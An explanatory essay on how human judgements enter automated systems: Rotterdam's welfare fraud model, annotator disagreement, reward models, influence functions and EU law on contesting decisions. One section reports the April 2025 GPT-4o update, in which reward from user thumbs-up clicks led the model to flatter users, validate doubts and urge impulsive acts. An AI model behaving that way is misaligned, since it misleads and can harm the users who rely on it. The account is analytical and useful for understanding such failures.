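The city accepted much of the criticism. It told Lighthouse Reports that its own tests had found similar bias and that it had changed the selection of variables four times before it dropped the model in 2021. It also agreed that the Dutch-language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. By mid-2023 it had paused work on a replacement.

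Rotterdam's city executive denied that it had wrongly branded anyone a fraudster. In Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), a written answer to the city council, the executive said that the model only helped to select people for re-examination, a periodic interview about whether their benefits still fitted their situation. It said that interviewers followed the same procedure whether the model or a random draw had selected someone. It also said that fraud investigations were separate, used no algorithm and always began with a concrete signal or report.

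If that is right, the score determined who was invited but did not influence the interviewer's conclusion, which would leave little room for automation bias. But the city gave no evidence that interviewers treated everyone alike, and an interviewer who knew about a high score might have looked harder. The city also said in its answer that re-examination isn't a way to detect fraud, which is hard to reconcile with the 2018 report, where a higher chance of catching fraudsters is listed among the project's intended benefits.

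Lighthouse Reports writes that some referrals led to home visits in which investigators reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. This could be consistent with the city's account if an interview raised a concern that led to a separate fraud investigation. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) sets out an independent committee's advice on the case. The committee accepted that a re-examination isn't formally a fraud investigation, but noted that recipients may experience the invitation as an accusation. It would allow this kind of profiling under strict conditions and keep age as a criterion, but it rejected assertiveness and professional appearance as criteria.

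Accenture promised "unbiased citizen outcomes" from the model in 2017, and the councillor Richard Moti said in 2021 that there was "no bias in both the input and output". Both had a reason to defend the project, and their statements don't show that the officials who used the scores trusted them more than a colleague's hunch. The scores had an effect whether or not anyone believed them, because the ranking determined whom the city called in. The model's continued use doesn't prove trust either, since officials who had already found bias kept using it while they changed the variables.

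Recipients had little chance to object to the caseworkers' part in their scores. *Gekleurde technologie*, a summary of a 2021 report by Rotterdam's Court of Audit (Rekenkamer Rotterdam), concluded that people couldn't clearly see the algorithm's role in their invitation. The city accepted all six of the auditors' recommendations.

The journalists needed nearly two years to obtain the material for their reconstruction. Rotterdam refused to give them the training data because of privacy concerns, but accidentally included it in the source code of a file of charts. They never got the fraud labels, so they could show that some groups scored higher, but not whether the model was wrong about them more often.

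### Thumbs-up clicks in a chatbot's training

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI describes the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's replies with several weighted reward signals, including correctness, safety and popularity with users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it acknowledges that users sometimes favour agreeable replies, as raters did in earlier experiments.

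A thumbs-up or thumbs-down, like a rater's choice between two answers, doesn't record why the person chose it. A user may press thumbs-up just because the chatbot praised his plan to quit his job.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the new signal, had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In an invented example of how this can happen, a candid reply scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.8. Two proposed changes would each move 15% of the total weight from the main signal to the thumbs signal.

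| Changes adopted | Weight on thumbs signal | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Either one | 15% | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Both | 30% | 0.64 | 0.66 |

A developer who tested each change separately would see the candid reply win both times, but the flattering reply would win with both changes in place. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights, and the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. The clicks probably contributed, but outsiders can't tell how much.

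### Why the testers' doubts lost

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of its evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares how users respond to different versions, the small number of people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly identify flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

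OpenAI says it launched the update because users had responded well, though it could have held it back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It later called the decision wrong.

The A/B results were largely people's opinions too, so it is odd to call only the testers subjective. OpenAI based the results on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The test also shared a weakness with the training, because both relied on thumbs-up clicks. A model rewarded for those clicks will tend to get more of them whether it has become more helpful or more flattering, so a good A/B result was weak evidence against flattery.

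Of the three cases, this one has the clearest record of what the decision-makers trusted, because they described it themselves. OpenAI gave aggregate figures more weight than its testers' impressions. This doesn't show that it favored the figures because software had collected them. The users may have greatly outnumbered the testers, and a manager who sided with the larger group might have done the same if the users had filled in paper questionnaires. OpenAI doesn't say how many testers had doubts or how strongly users preferred the update, so it is hard to judge how unreasonable the decision was at the time.

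By the Sunday after the launch, OpenAI knew the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help if people tire of flattery, but a user who enjoys it for months may still report being satisfied.

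The longer account is more specific. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as grounds for blocking a launch. It would also block a launch because of testers' impressions, even when the A/B results looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some models early and to publish known limitations with each update. The commitment on testers' impressions is the most relevant here because it lets a doubt that nobody can quantify affect the outcome, and Mara's doubt never could. OpenAI made these promises within days of the rollback, so its account contains no evidence of how well they worked.

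### How the cases became public

These cases prove that human judgements can pass through software and affect people as if they were a machine's output. They aren't evidence of how often this happens or does harm, because people investigated them for reasons connected to the outcome. Williams's lawyers examined ShotSpotter because he was in jail on a murder charge. OpenAI explained its reward signals because the update had failed in public.

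The journalists chose Rotterdam's model, which had also drawn criticism before they published their findings, partly because they could get access to it. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) reports that they made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries, and that of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam was willing to share its code. A city this open may also be unusually careful, so the models that other cities kept secret could be worse.

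Successful human checks are much less likely to become public than failed ones. When a ShotSpotter employee correctly recognises a backfiring truck that the software had classified as gunfire, no police arrive, so nobody is jailed and no lawyer asks for the recording. The 10% of classifications that reviewers overruled may include thousands of such corrections, or far fewer.

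## Keeping the human source of a judgement on record

Michael Williams was already in jail when it came out that ShotSpotter's software and its employee had disagreed about the noise. A company can avoid such late discoveries by recording who made each judgement and under what conditions, and by passing that record on with the output. Keeping the record takes little effort, but tracing one output back to the labels behind it is much harder. Nobody seems to have tested the most obvious way to show a reviewer where a verdict came from. In the closest experiment, people who saw that a machine's two sources agreed caught fewer of its mistakes.

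### An entry for one label

Mara's company keeps two columns, one for the text and one for a 1 or a 0. A fuller entry for her label on the tomato message might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Message 48213, shown without the thread |
| Annotator | R-0417 (a pseudonym) |
| Instructions | Version 3.2, "when unsure, prefer harmful" |
| Answer | Harmful |
| Confidence | Low, "probably a joke" |
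| Time spent | 14 seconds |
| Machine help | None, no score on screen |
| Other answers | R-0388: harmful. R-0502: not harmful, had read the thread |
| Later edits | Script stored the majority answer as 1 |

The company's software can log most of these fields automatically, but Mara has to enter her confidence herself. If that takes two seconds, and three people judge each of 300,000 messages, the company pays for 500 extra hours of work. Asking about a random tenth of the messages would take 50 hours and still show which kinds of message leave reviewers unsure. The company could also repeat some items to check each annotator's consistency. A "reliable" badge would hide much of the variation between annotators, though, because Ghafouri and colleagues found no clear gap between good annotators and bad ones.

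The field for machine help lets a developer tell which labels began as a machine's suggestion. Those labels can be wrong because a person accepted a wrong suggestion or changed a correct one. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the sceptics missed fewer mistakes but also changed more suggestions that were right.

Later edits can matter just as much. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 people judged medical images with an AI's help. Some images were graded KL1, meaning doubtful osteoarthritis. When the researchers counted KL1 as negative, participants had wrongly accepted the AI's answer 354 times, including 247 false alarms. When they counted KL1 as positive, participants had done so 533 times, all missed cases, even though their answers were the same. A developer who had stored only "positive" or "negative" for each image couldn't have made this comparison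 or known it was needed.

### Describing a whole dataset

The best-known template for describing whole datasets comes from *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, which proposes that every dataset come with a document explaining why and how its creators made it and what it is suitable for. *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021) cites that proposal and applies the same concern to the people who label data. Its successor, *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), sets out questions for each stage of a crowdsourced labelling project.

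The first questions are about the task, including the precise instructions and any risks to annotators. Later questions cover whether the annotators include people the resulting model will affect, what the annotators were paid, and how their individual answers relate to the labels in the released dataset. The last questions are about maintenance, such as whether an annotator can withdraw their data.

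A reader could learn from a completed sheet that Mara's company told reviewers to prefer "harmful" when unsure, but not that Mara thought this particular message was a joke. The company needs the individual entries for that, and it needs the sheet because nobody will read 900,000 entries to find out how it recruited its reviewers.

Díaz and colleagues illustrate the questions with an invented dataset of 20,000 tweets that people rate for toxicity. Its developers pick several tweets that they consider unambiguously toxic and screen out any annotator who disagrees. Their aim is to exclude people who take part in hateful communities, which is defensible, but the screening would also exclude some people who have a high threshold for calling something toxic. A user of the dataset would be unlikely to discover this from the labels alone. The paper doesn't test whether completing the sheets leads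 to better datasets.

Xu and colleagues cite an analysis showing that developers of major language models virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. Nvidia's public preference dataset HelpSteer2 is an encouraging exception. It first included only the average of several annotators' scores, but a later release includes each person's score. Xu and colleagues want other datasets to do the same, though they acknowledge that preserving disagreement takes more money and computing.

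### Who else might read the entry

A pseudonym protects Mara less than it seems to. Suppose the company publishes the labels of 300 reviewers along with each person's sex, age band and region. Two sexes, six age bands and ten regions make 120 combinations, so on average only 2.5 reviewers share each one, and many will be the only person in theirs. Díaz and colleagues warn developers about this risk. The company can reduce it by publishing individual labels without the personal details and reporting those details only as totals.

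A pseudonym barely protects Mara inside the company, because somebody has to know who she is to pay her. Díaz and colleagues report that 94% of crowdworkers in one survey had had work rejected or gone unpaid, that the people who commission tasks can block workers who give them feedback, and that Amazon reportedly suspended workers' accounts on its crowdwork platform for criticising the company. If Mara's manager docks her pay for slow answers or for disagreeing with the majority, she will learn to answer quickly, guess what her colleagues will say and always report that she is sure, which would make even a detailed record worthless. A company that wants honest entries has to keep them away from whoever decides pay and dismissals, and its reviewers have to believe that it does.

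### Models that keep the disagreement

Once a developer has everyone's individual answers, they can train the model on all of them instead of only the most common one. The table gives six possible outputs for a 60:40 split. In the first three rows, 60% of reviewers would mark a message harmful and 40% would not. In the last three, 60% of raters give a chatbot's reply 5 out of 5 and 40% give it 1.

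| Model | Output |
|---|---|
| Classifier trained on majority votes | Harmful |
| Classifier trained on every vote | 60% of reviewers would say "harmful" |
| Jury learning, with half the seats for forum moderators | 45% of this jury would say "harmful" |
| Reward model with a single score | 3.4 |
| Reward model with a mean and a spread | 3.4, with a standard deviation of 2.0 |
| Reward model with a probability for each score | 60% chance of a 5, 40% chance of a 1 |

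The second row is a large improvement on the first, but in *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue that it still leaves out who disagrees and why, which is what a decision-maker most needs to know. Their method trains a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a new item. The developer then specifies the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men. The software repeatedly draws annotators who fit, predicts their votes and reports a typical result.

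Suppose that 80% of the reviewers have never moderated a forum, and 70% of them would call the message harmful. The other 20% have been moderators, and only 20% of them would call it harmful. Overall, 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60% say "harmful". A jury with six seats for each group gives (70% + 20%)/2 = 45%, so the verdict changes to "not harmful". The software can also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision. Here, the verdict of a twelve-person jury changes once moderators hold five of the seats, so the developer can see that it depends on a choice about whom to ask.

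Gordon and colleagues had 18 moderators of online communities design juries for judging toxic comments. Non-White people had 2.9 times as much representation on these juries as in the original dataset, and the juries changed 14% of the classifications. Predictions of individual annotators' ratings were off by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives everyone the same prediction. These changes show that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new verdicts were better, since the moderators and the original annotators may have wanted different things.

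A jury's verdict could also acquire false authority, because "45% of this jury" sounds like a count of votes even though no juror has seen the message or voted. The method also depends on storing annotators' personal characteristics, which increases the privacy risk that a pseudonym was meant to reduce.

Some disagreement doesn't depend on who is judging. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that with repeated judgements, researchers can estimate how much of the variation comes from an ambiguous item, an annotator's stable habits, a difference between groups or a change in context. To do this, they need to know who disagreed with whom and on which items, which a stored percentage such as 60% doesn't show.

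### Reward models with more than one number

The reply in the last three rows of the table has an average rating of 3.4. A reply that 60 people rate 3 and 40 people rate 4 has the same average, although nobody hates it. A reward model that outputs a single score can't distinguish the two replies. Distributional reward models, including the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, output a spread of possible scores instead.

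*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) sorts these models into three kinds. Some give a mean and a variance, some give a probability for each category of score, and some consist of several reward models and use the differences between them. The first kind can record that people disagree about the reply, but it represents their scores as a single hump centred on 3.4, a score nobody gave, whereas the second can show the two camps.

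The first kind has another problem when the data consists of comparisons. If each answer's score follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 60:40 split requires the fraction inside the brackets to be about 0.25. A gap of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1 fits perfectly, but so does a gap of 2.5 with a combined spread of 10. The comparisons fix only the ratio, so the model's estimate of how much people disagree may be partly arbitrary. The paper's remedy is to add rough labels such as "good", "normal" and "bad" for single answers. Since preference datasets usually lack such labels, it gets them from other reward models or a language model. The record of human disagreement then rests partly on a machine's judgement, and this too should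 go in the documentation.

Researchers can check these models against repeated human ratings. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) compared its model's output with the individual scores in HelpSteer2 and found that human ratings often formed clusters or opposing camps. The model's output had several peaks more often on examples where people disagreed more. This is good evidence that the model detects disagreement, but it doesn't show that a chatbot trained with it would serve the minority better.

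Whether the minority benefits depends on what the developer does next. If the developer uses the mean of 3.4 as the reward in training, the split between the two camps is lost again. The developer could instead penalise replies that a large minority rated 1, or train different chatbots for different groups. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work on finding the best single chatbot for users of several types, and notes that this may require knowing which annotator or type of annotator gave each label. Datasets often omit this information.

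### Tracing an output back to its labels

Influence functions work in the opposite direction, from a finished model to the labels that shaped it. They estimate how the model's error on some trusted examples would change if one training label counted slightly more. For a label z,

influence(z) = −∇L(trusted)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

The rightmost term, ∇ℓ(z), is the gradient of the error on that label, and training pushes the model's internal numbers in the opposite direction. H is a matrix describing how sharply the average training error curves as those numbers change, so multiplying by its inverse converts the push into a shift in those numbers. The leftmost term converts that shift into a change in the error on the trusted examples. A positive influence means that giving the label more weight would make the model worse on those examples.

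In the simplest case, the model is a single number fitted to five answers, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, where 1 means "harmful" and 0 means "not harmful". The fitted number is 0.6. If the error is half the squared difference, H is 1 and each gradient is 0.6 minus the answer. If a trusted expert answers 0, each "harmful" label has an influence of −(0.6 − 0) × (0.6 − 1) = +0.24, and each "not harmful" label has an influence of −(0.6 − 0) × (0.6 − 0) = −0.36. If the expert answers 1, the signs are reversed. Influence functions therefore identify the labels that conflict with the trusted examples. If the expert shares the reviewers' bias, the functions will identify the labels from reviewers who were right.

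Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested whether influence functions could find biased feedback. They took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer replies in one test, and 4.17% to favour flattering or over-agreeable replies in another. They trained a reward model on each version and calculated each label's influence on the model's performance on a trusted set, in which the preferred replies were short or free of flattery. A flipped label chosen at random scored higher than a random untouched one 80% of the time for length and 71% of the time for flattery. Other scoring methods reached about 60%.

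Those figures are good enough for deciding which labels a person should check first, but not for deleting labels automatically. Suppose a developer chooses a cut-off that catches 70% of the length-biased labels and wrongly flags 25% of the rest, which is about what to expect from a score of 80%. That cut-off would flag about 690 of the 984 biased labels and about 3,500 sound ones, so only one flag in six would be correct.

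The team also tried the method on the original labels. People checked the 100 labels that looked most harmful and judged 47 wrong, 38 right and 15 a tie. Of 100 labels picked at random, they judged 13 wrong. This is the most persuasive result in the paper because nobody had planted the errors, although the acknowledgements thank only two people for the checking. The 13% is fairly close to the 18.4% that Gemini found in a random sample of the same dataset's test pairs.

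Fifty trusted examples were enough to detect the planted biases, but they had to resemble the training data. When the team used trusted examples from HelpSteer2 instead, the figure fell from 80% to 62%.

Another experiment tested whether influence scores could help a non-expert labeller judge more like an expert. It simulated both labellers, an expert called Alice and a non-expert called Bob. Both chose between replies using the same four human ratings, for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but they weighted the ratings differently. Alice labelled 432 pairs and Bob labelled 8,218. The software identified which of Bob's labels most helped or hurt a reward model's performance on Alice's pairs, then adjusted his weights accordingly. His agreement with her rose by 15.8%, and the accuracy of a reward model trained on his labels rose by 2.2%. The experiment did not test whether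 a person could learn this way. A real labeller might also disagree with the expert about how correct a reply was, which the simulation ruled out, and would probably study a few examples instead of recalculating weights from thousands.

### How far to trust the trace

Exact influence takes too much computation to calculate for a large language model, so all of these methods approximate it. Min and colleagues' method took about 11 hours to process 100,000 comparisons, while an earlier method took almost 29. They couldn't check their scores against the exact values, so they judged the scores by how well they identified biased labels.

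Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, checked the accuracy of a related family of methods, which follow an example's effect through each step of training. They removed an example from one step, reran the rest of the training and measured what changed. They then compared the true ranking of examples with the estimated one, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. On a Llama model with a billion parameters, the standard method scored only 0.16–0.33. Much of the error arose because the method assumed a simpler training algorithm than developers normally use, and correcting this raised the scores to 0.28–0.67. The best scores came with the smallest training steps, and examples used early in training were harder to trace than those used near the end.

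Recording the necessary data now slows training less than it used to. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) added 2.6% to the training time of a model with a billion parameters and 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion, less than half the overhead of the best alternative. But its scores were no better at finding mislabelled examples than simple measures that need almost no extra computation. This seems to conflict with Min and colleagues' results, possibly because they were looking for one known bias and had built a trusted set to expose it.

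A different approach is to train the model to label its answers with their source. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, gave each training dataset a tag and trained a model to add the right tag to its answer whenever a developer put a special marker before the question. Across five datasets and two models, the tag was correct about 96% of the time. A small separate classifier was correct about 98% of the time, but it has to run as an extra step.

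The datasets covered different subjects, including medical advice and hazardous knowledge, which probably made them easier to tell apart. Two batches of similar messages that reviewers had labelled under different instructions would presumably be harder. The tag also identifies a dataset rather than a person. Mo and colleagues chose this because a model's behaviour usually comes from patterns across many examples, and developers usually fix it by removing or reweighting whole datasets. For Tom, a correct tag might show that his message was scored by a model trained on last spring's contractor labels. It would show which instructions to look up, but not that Mara had doubts.

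### What the reviewer sees

The employee who handles Tom's appeal currently sees a score of 0.86 and the words "violation detected". Suppose that five people had labelled the message and the screen instead showed "three of five raters, no expert". If each rater is independently right 70% of the time and the odds start even, a three-to-two vote makes it 70% likely that the message is harmful, the same as a single rater's vote would, because the other four votes cancel out. A four-to-one vote would make it 93% likely and a five-to-none vote almost 99%, but the screen could show "violation detected" in all three cases.

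No rater saw Tom's message, so in the new wording the company could truthfully say only that reviewers disagreed about similar messages, and only if it had kept their individual votes.

No published experiment seems to compare these two displays. The closest is probably in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), which asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI. Everyone saw the AI's overall verdict. Half also saw two separate verdicts behind it, one based on the photographs and the other on the car's specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the two agreed.

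| | Saw overall verdict only | Also saw the two separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Sources agreed: followed correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Sources agreed: overrode wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Sources disagreed: followed correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Sources disagreed: overrode wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

People treated agreement as confirmation even though it did not indicate whether the AI was right. When they could see disagreement, they ignored it. That was reasonable in this experiment, since the AI was just as accurate in those cases and participants had not been told that disagreement was a warning. Following the AI more often also did them no harm overall. Even the most accurate group was right only 66.9% of the time, less often than if they had accepted every AI verdict. The figures for wrong advice come from only eight cars in each category, so their exact size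 is uncertain.

Both verdicts came from the same AI model, and people might react differently to verdicts from human raters. Agreement among independent people is also evidence. But if all five raters saw a message without its thread, "five of five" could make a shared mistake more convincing than "violation detected" did. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict. This might work for a while, but reviewers who use the system every day would soon learn that the verdicts agree whenever they aren't shown separately. It would probably be better to state what the raters saw, for example "none saw the conversation".

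Showing people the labels can also mislead them. In *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, Chen and Sundar (2023) introduced 430 people to a fictitious AI that read facial expressions. Some saw a sample of its training labels that was all correct, and others saw one that was half wrong. The correct sample made the training data seem far more credible, and people who found the data credible trusted the AI more. Some participants then saw the AI classify two White faces correctly and two Black faces incorrectly. For them, the correct sample no longer increased belief that the AI was competent, but it still increased stated willingness to act on its advice. A company could easily exploit this by choosing which labels to show.

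The source of the labels, whether a crowdworker or the participant, made no significant difference. Chen and Sundar suggest that the gap in quality was so obvious that the source could have little effect. Mara's labels would be a better test because nobody can tell at a glance whether they are right.

Reasons may be more useful than counts. *Ambiguity-aware AI Assistants for Medical Data Analysis* (Schaekermann, 2020) compared a conventional assistant with one designed for cases on which experts disagree. Gordon and colleagues describe what appears to be the same study, and say that people reviewed more of the contentious cases themselves when the assistant gave arguments for competing answers. Ideally, the employee handling Tom's appeal would also check the hard cases herself. A note such as "One reviewer had read the thread and thought it was a joke" would give her something to check, which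 a count such as "three of five" would not.

Naming people has its own risk. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, readers found fallacious comments more logical when they thought a human had written them. The words "no expert" may reduce that extra trust, but they could also lead a reviewer to dismiss good labels, and "expert" on its own could lead the reviewer to trust labels too much. Díaz and colleagues describe a study in which medical experts were more likely than laypeople to report, wrongly, that a text stated a medical fact, because they already knew the fact was true. In another study they describe, people with ties to Chicago neighbourhoods labelled posts by gang-involved young people very differently from trained graduate students in social work. For the tomato message, the best-qualified rater might be another member of the gardening group.

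## Challenging a decision that rests on human labels or flags

A full record of how reviewers disagreed helps Tom only if he can see it and get its mistakes corrected. Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to learn the basis of a decision, dispute it and have it changed. European Union law gives Tom some of this ability. It lets people ask how a machine used their own data and requires larger platforms to hear appeals, but it barely covers the labels that contractors put on other people's messages.

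### What Tom would need

Tom's notice said only that the system had "detected" a violation. A useful notice would also give the score of 0.86 and the cut-off of 0.8, and state that nobody had read his message or the conversation around it. Tom would then know to send the earlier messages about the board game with his appeal.

He also needs a reviewer who hasn't seen the score. In the heart-sound experiment, doctors who gave their own answer first still abandoned correct answers after seeing the AI's, so the appeal screen should never show the score. The reviewer would lose little information, because every message they see scored above 0.8 and the score barely distinguishes one appeal from another.

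Finally, someone has to correct the training table, which is easy to overlook because the appeal looks finished once the message is restored. Suppose the table holds 100 joking threats like Tom's, and reviewers marked 85 of them harmful. A classifier that can't tell the jokes apart scores each new one at about 0.85, and the site removes it. Twenty people whose messages were marked harmful appeal and win. If the site restores their messages but doesn't correct the table, the next version of the classifier learns from the same 85 labels and scores the next joke at about 0.85 again, even if it comes from someone who has just won an appeal. If the site also changes the 20 labels, the score falls to about 0.65 and such jokes stay up.

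The error can grow if the site trains on its own removals. Say it removes another 100 jokes, five people win appeals, and it files the other 95 as harmful, as if everyone who didn't appeal had agreed with the machine's decision. The table now has 180 harmful labels out of 200, and the score rises to 0.90.

Correcting only the labels that people appeal would create a different bias. Most appeals come from people whose messages were removed, so nearly all the corrections would lower scores, including the scores of real threats that read like jokes. After a run of successful appeals, it would be better to relabel a random sample of similar messages, this time showing labelers the thread each message came from.

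### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them similarly significantly. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

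The leading ruling is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency in the case. A lender refused a woman known as OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. The agency told her what her score was and roughly how it calculated scores, but it refused to disclose the factors and their weights because they were trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

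The Court held that producing the score was itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. If only the bank made a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation of the score, and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to give one. The Court wanted to close that gap, which Tom would also face if his site had bought its classifier from another company.

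The score counts as a decision because of a factual finding about what banks do with it (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A score's legal status therefore depends partly on how far people defer to it. Such deference will be hard to prove in closer cases because, as with ShotSpotter's reviewers, frequent agreement with a score doesn't show that people are following it.

Tom may not be able to use Article 22. The site removed his message automatically, but losing one joke may not affect him "similarly significantly". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, put guidelines covering such questions out for consultation in September 2025. Under them, removing content or suspending an account may qualify, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Services Act and the GDPR quo vadis*. Someone who sold plants through an account that was then suspended would have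 a much stronger case than Tom.

The SCHUFA judgment also quotes a German rule that set conditions on a human input, a creditor's report of an unpaid bill, which is similar to flagging a message. Lenders could use a score based on such claims only if each claim qualified in one of five ways, such as through a court judgment. Another way required two written notices, a wait of at least four weeks after the first, and a warning that a credit agency might take the debt into account. The debtor also must not have disputed the claim, so an objection ruled out that route. The gardener who wrote about the tomatoes had no such chance to answer the stranger's flag before Mara saw it. The referring court seriously doubted that the German rule was compatible with Article 22, because it regulated the use of scores and not their creation.

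### What the explanation has to cover

The other main ruling came from a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract. An Austrian mobile operator turned a customer down because an automated assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. But her credit score was good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

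According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because few people could understand it. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company believes the explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much she may see. National law can't automatically refuse access whenever a trade secret is involved.

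If this ruling covers Tom, he might learn that the word "dead" raised his score and that adding "in the game" would have lowered it. That would be useful, but it would explain only what the classifier did with his words. Mara labeled somebody else's message, so a complete description of how the site used Tom's data could leave out her label.

The gardener, unlike Tom, may have a right to correct the label. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the same court held that an examiner's comments on a script were the candidate's personal data. It added that such comments could be inaccurate if they failed to record what the examiner thought. By analogy, the gardener could ask to see the label on the tomato message and argue that "harmful" misrecords Mara's view that it was "probably a joke". A court might well refuse to extend *Nowak* to a training label, and the company would reply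 that Mara did press "harmful". Even if the argument worked, the gardener has little reason to pursue a label that now mainly hurts strangers such as Tom, who has no right to correct data about the gardener.

The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft among member states no longer included the change. Member states agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the EU institutions will negotiate with each other next. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies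 in December 2026.

### Duties that start in December 2027

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating labels. It covers the data behind "high-risk" AI systems and requires developers to properly manage steps such as annotation and labelling. Developers must also state what the data are supposed to measure and make sure the data are as free of errors as possible for the system's purpose. Someone who trained a dress-code detector on people's descriptions of skirts, and then used it to decide who had broken the rules, would struggle to justify that choice.

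Article 14 requires a high-risk system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. These abilities concern the output the overseer sees, so an overseer could have all of them without knowing that the labellers disagreed or what instructions they were given.

Neither article applies yet, because a separate law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both when it took effect on 27 July 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, hiring and welfare eligibility. The date for AI in regulated products is 2 August 2028. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, systems already on the market by then generally have to comply only if their design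 changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A city that started using a welfare model like Rotterdam's in early 2027 could therefore keep it unchanged for more than three years before Article 10 applied.

Article 10 also does not let an affected person ask for the labelling instructions. Developers describe their labelling procedures in technical documentation written for regulators and the bodies that assess products. Smaller companies may now provide this documentation in simplified form, according to the amending law reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

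Article 86 does give the affected person a right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*, the right covers decisions that an organisation takes on the basis of a listed high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if a human official made the decision, so it covers cases outside the GDPR's "solely automated" test. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

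A welfare recipient could use Article 86 to learn that a risk score had led to a cut in benefits. The office might also have to disclose a caseworker's comment used in the score, if the comment was a main element of the decision. The recipient would find it much harder to obtain the "fraud" and "no fraud" labels that officials had attached to other people years earlier.

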